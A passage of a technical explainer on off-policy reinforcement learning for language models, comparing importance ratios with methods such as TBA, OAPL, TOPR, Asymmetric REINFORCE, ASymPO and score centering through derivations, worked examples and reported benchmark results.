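An unbiased gradient requires the ratio. Suppose a trainer multiplies each old response's REINFORCE term by some weight $w(y)$. The average matches the current policy's gradient for every possible reward only if $\mu(y)\,w(y) = \pi(y)$, which makes $w$ the importance ratio.

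The claim that good learning needs an unbiased gradient has much less support. Capped, clipped and token-level ratios all give biased gradients, yet developers train good models with them. A loss can also have its minimum at the right policy even if its gradient never equals the gradient of the average reward.

### An equation that holds for every response

The KL-penalised objective of RLHF has a known best policy. Define

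$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$$

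The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. Writing $V^\star$ for $\beta\log Z$, it satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = R(y) - V^\star$$

This equation holds for each response separately, whether the current policy, an old policy or a person wrote it. $V^\star$ is the constant that the pairwise loss in the CoPG dispute relied on. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.72$, $V^\star$ is 0.66, so the log-probability of A must rise by 0.34/0.72 = 0.47 and that of B must fall by 0.66/0.72 = 0.92. The probabilities then go from 0.5 each to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

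A trainer can fit a model to this equation by minimising the squared difference between its two sides. Each response then moves the weights along

$$\left(R(y) - V^\star - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

which is REINFORCE with an advantage that shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the target. However often B appears in an old batch, the push against it stops once its probability reaches 0.2.

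### Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony

Bartoldson and colleagues built TBA, an asynchronous system that trains with this squared loss. The reference is the starting model, so the trainer can compute both log-probabilities itself. The trainer estimates $V^\star$ as the average of $R - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ over a group of responses to the same prompt, usually 20.

One GPU trains while the others fill a replay buffer, and every $k$ updates they exchange weights and data. For a fraction $m$ of prompts, the trainer uses responses from the latest exchange, which are at most $2k-1$ updates old. For the rest, it can use responses of any age, chosen partly by their reward.

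On school mathematics, TBA started from the same model as Noukhovitch and colleagues. Three TBA runs averaged 54.6% accuracy after 82 minutes, while asynchronous Online DPO had reached 52.6% in 129 minutes. But the TBA runs used $k = 2$ and $m = 0.95$, so 95% of prompts had responses at most 3 updates old. More frequent exchanges improved accuracy. Reducing the penalty $\beta$ also improved it, until training became unstable at about 0.003.

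The summarization runs, with $k = 10$ and $m = 0.5$, are a better test of old data. The 410-million-parameter model won 86% of comparisons with human summaries, compared with 86% for PPO and 85% for Online DPO at about the same divergence from the starting model. When Bartoldson and colleagues varied only the share of recent data, the win rate was 67% at $m = 0.4$, 82% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.6, so old responses were usable as long as about half of the data was recent.

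Some of the reported speedups have other causes. On summarization, TBA was about 5 times as fast as asynchronous Online DPO, but those TBA runs trained on 41,000 to 68,000 summaries, compared with 131,000 for Online DPO. On another task, a Llama model learned to write prompts that draw harmful answers from a second model. Training took 5.7 hours instead of 37.4, but used eight GPUs instead of one, so total GPU time went up. In the final version of the paper, Bartoldson and colleagues add models up to Qwen 2.5 7B and report that accuracy stays high as asynchrony grows.

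### The sampler as the reference

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use the inference engine's policy $\mu$ as the reference instead of the starting model. Their method, OAPL, minimises

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \big(R(y) - \hat V^\star\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V^\star = \beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{R(y_i)/\beta}$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_G$ are the sampler's responses to one prompt. When the engine receives new weights, the reference changes too, and the system empties its buffer so that all the data comes from one policy. The penalty therefore limits movement within one interval but not over the whole run.

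In the mathematics experiment, OAPL trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sending new weights to the engine every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used data at most one update old and corrected for engine mismatch with importance ratios. OAPL outperformed it on three competition benchmarks, whether the model had 1, 5 or 10 attempts. The model's entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL also remained stable when new weights were sent only every 100 updates.

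The coding experiment used much older data. Ritter and colleagues generated eight responses per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model, dropped the problems it never solved, and trained on the rest for about 400 updates without sending new weights to the generator. They then generated responses to 4,000 problems and made four more passes over those. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. It used about 200,000 responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. This is good evidence that very old data can be useful, though they chose the best of four checkpoints on the test benchmark and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

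These experiments are weaker evidence for the theory because OAPL in practice uses two different values of $\beta$. In the mathematics runs, Ritter and colleagues tried 1 and 5 for estimating $V^\star$, and 0.01 and 0.001 in the squared loss. With 1 and 0.01 in the two-answer example, $\hat V^\star$ is 0.62, so the loss sets a target increase of (1 − 0.62)/0.01 = 38 in the log-probability of A. The increase can be at most 0.69, because A starts at a probability of 0.5. The fitted policy would choose A almost always, whereas the best policy for a single $\beta$ of 1 would choose it 73% of the time. With such settings, OAPL is close to REINFORCE with a weak penalty.

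### Why it still matters which responses were sampled

The equation determines the policy only if the data covers all the responses that matter. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and the old data contains only B and C. TBA's loss compares responses within a group, so it is zero whenever the ratio of B's probability to C's is correct. A could have a probability of 0.001 or 0.9 without changing the loss.

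The model must also be able to satisfy the equation for all responses at once. A network shares its weights across responses, so fixing the error on one can create an error on another. Suppose a model can only change the log-probabilities of two kinds of response by the same amount, and the equation requires +0.4 for the first kind and −0.2 for the second. The least-squares solution is the average weighted by the data, which is +0.34 if 90% of the data is of the first kind and −0.14 if only 10% is. The sampler therefore affects which responses have larger errors, even though its probabilities don't appear in the loss.

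This reply explains why TBA needs recent data and why OAPL discards its buffer after each delivery of weights. It isn't an argument for importance ratios, because they can't supply the missing responses either.

### Why old failures are more dangerous than old successes

Other methods keep the policy gradient but change how much good and bad responses count. They treat the two differently because the size of an update depends on the response's probability. If an answer is a single token with probability $\pi$, a REINFORCE step on it changes the token's logit in proportion to the advantage times $1-\pi$. The change therefore shrinks toward zero as a successful answer becomes certain, but approaches its full size as a failed answer's probability approaches 0, even though the model already rarely gives that answer.

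Lowering the probability of a failed response also raises the probability of every other response, mainly those that are already likely, and these may be wrong too, whereas training on a success raises the probability of the particular response that succeeded.

Le Roux and colleagues therefore use the importance ratio only for failures. In their method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), successes get a weight of 1, and failures get their sequence ratio, capped at 1:

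$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}} \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) \;+\; \sum_{y\ \text{bad}} \mu(y)\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right) R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

A success that the current policy has become unlikely to produce still gets its full weight, whereas an exact ratio would almost ignore it.

In Le Roux and colleagues' school mathematics runs, REINFORCE without the ratio lost accuracy, PPO made little progress, and DPO did well but finished clearly behind TOPR. Training on successes alone was stable but substantially less accurate. TOPR did best when successes made up only 10% to 20% of the training data by weight. In a longer run with several rounds of generation, keeping one success per problem and filling the rest of the batch with failures raised accuracy from 75.4% to 79.6%. So failures are useful for training if their weight falls as the model learns from them.

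Exact sequence ratios did as well as TOPR under ordinary conditions. But when 60% of the data were failures and the researchers greatly loosened the limit on gradient size, exact ratios made the model worse than it was before training, while TOPR still improved it.

These responses had at most 512 tokens. On much longer ones, sequence ratios can fall to almost zero. TOPR would then ignore nearly every failed response that the policy has become less likely to produce, much like DeepSeek's mask for failed responses.

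Asymmetric REINFORCE, which Arnal and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses no importance ratio and instead lowers the baseline by a constant $\delta$. If a fraction $p$ of the responses to a prompt succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a success gets an advantage of $1-p+\delta$ and a failure gets $-(p-\delta)$. With $p = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, these are 0.85 and −0.15 instead of 0.75 and −0.25. If $\delta$ is larger than $p$, failures also get a positive advantage, so training reinforces them too.

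Yao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that imitates the old policy's responses, the pull toward the sampler described earlier. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), this gives a performance guarantee even if the data covers only the responses of one good policy, a much weaker requirement than full coverage. The sign is worth checking before copying the formula, because *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) prints the shift with the opposite sign, which would reinforce failures.

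Le Roux and colleagues object that guaranteeing stability generally requires a baseline as low as the worst reward, at which point failed rollouts no longer contribute to the update. The benchmark results are mixed. In one comparison on stale data, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* reports an average of 48.4% for Asymmetric REINFORCE and 46.4% for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but 1 to 4.5 points lower on the three sets of AMC and AIME contest problems.

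### Training without the sampler's probabilities

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, want to avoid recording the sampler's probabilities at all. Their trainer receives only the tokens and the reward. For each response it computes $S$, the average negative log-probability of the tokens under the current policy, and divides the response's loss by that number:

$$L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g\,\frac{S_g}{\mathrm{sg}(S_g)}$$

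Here sg means the optimiser treats the value as a constant. If the average token probability in a failed response falls from 0.9 to 0.5, $S$ rises from 0.11 to 0.69, and the weight falls by a factor of about 6.6.

Liu and colleagues prove that the loss contributions of successes and failures then sum to zero. This is little evidence of stability, because an optimiser follows the gradient of the loss, not its value. The gradient equals that of $\sum_g A_g\log S_g$, and this sum still has no lower limit as a failure becomes less likely. The table compares how strongly each method pushes down the logit of a failed single-token answer that had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy. The row for Asymmetric REINFORCE assumes a baseline low enough to halve the failure's advantage.

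| Current probability of the failure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| TOPR | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| ASymPO | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

ASymPO weakens the push on a failure as the failure becomes less likely, but far more slowly than the ratio in TOPR does. The upward push on a successful token normally fades to zero as the token's probability approaches 1, but dividing by $S$ keeps it close to full strength, which could make the policy too certain.

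A simpler version multiplies the advantage of every failure by a fixed number below 1. Liu and colleagues found that this alone made training substantially more stable, which supports their view that old failures caused much of the instability.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026) found in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that successful rollouts can also destabilise training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with small artificial differences between the sampler's weights and the trainer's. When the sampler never received new weights, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When it received them after every step, those rewards were the least stable, and rewards centred within each group were the most stable.

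To explain this, they split the expected update at a given prefix into two parts. Write $s = \nabla\log\pi(y_t)$ for the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, which statisticians call the score:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

A positive average reward pulls the policy toward the sampler. This drift is harmless if the sampler is fixed, because the policy eventually reaches it. But if the sampler copies the trainer's weights and always adds the same error, it moves along with the policy, so the error accumulates.

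Centering rewards within a group doesn't remove the drift, because the average advantage is zero over whole responses but not at each prefix. For example, it is positive after a correct first half and negative after a mistake. Score centering removes the drift by subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]$ from the score at every prefix. It uses no importance ratios, but it requires the sampler's probabilities for tokens it didn't sample.

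Saving the full distribution for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore save only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the rest with the trainer's probabilities. This worked as well as the full distribution and added less than 1% to the running time. The saved data still takes up about 10 megabytes for a response of 10,000 tokens, roughly 250 times as much as the log-probabilities that an importance ratio needs.

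They compared the methods on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose sampler ran at reduced precision:

| Sampler | Plain policy gradient | Capped token ratios | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58%, stable | not reported | not reported |
| The same, with a 4-bit KV cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit KV cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

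The figures are accuracies on the training problems. Score centering helped most when the mismatch was far more severe than most developers would accept.

Score centering is less suited to stale data. In a smaller model whose sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, it performed better with capped or masked ratios than alone. In the three-answer example from the CoPG dispute, it makes the same changes as uncorrected REINFORCE until new weights arrive, so it would also end up choosing B although A is better.

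Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Regularized Score Centering* that longer intervals between deliveries make score centering less reliable. They point out that the advantages still describe how the old policy would finish each response. To keep the policy close to the sampler, they add a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ at each position. Combined with capped ratios, this method scored highest on all six agent tasks they tried, including shopping, games and software engineering. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, it beat score centering by 14.3%.

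The capped ratios probably matter as much as the penalty. In the two-answer example, the divergence from the old policy cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the objective without ratios improves without limit as B becomes less likely. A finite penalty can't offset that improvement indefinitely, but a ratio that shrinks with B's probability can limit it.

### Which methods still need recorded probabilities

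Avoiding importance ratios often doesn't avoid the need to record probabilities:

| Method | What the sampler must save besides tokens and rewards |
|---|---|
| TBA | Nothing for the loss, but the model version for choosing recent data |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | Nothing |
| ASymPO | Nothing |
| TOPR | Log-probabilities of failed responses |
| OAPL | Log-probabilities of all responses |
| Score centering | The most likely tokens at each position and their log-probabilities |

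A developer can therefore do without recorded probabilities when fitting a model to a fixed reference, imitating old successes, or making failed responses less likely with a rule that uses only the current policy. The developer still needs them to estimate the current policy's average reward or exact gradient from old responses, limit how far the policy moves from the sampler, compute the effective sample size, or measure engine mismatch. The log-probabilities of the sampled tokens take so little space that they are worth saving even when the loss doesn't use them.
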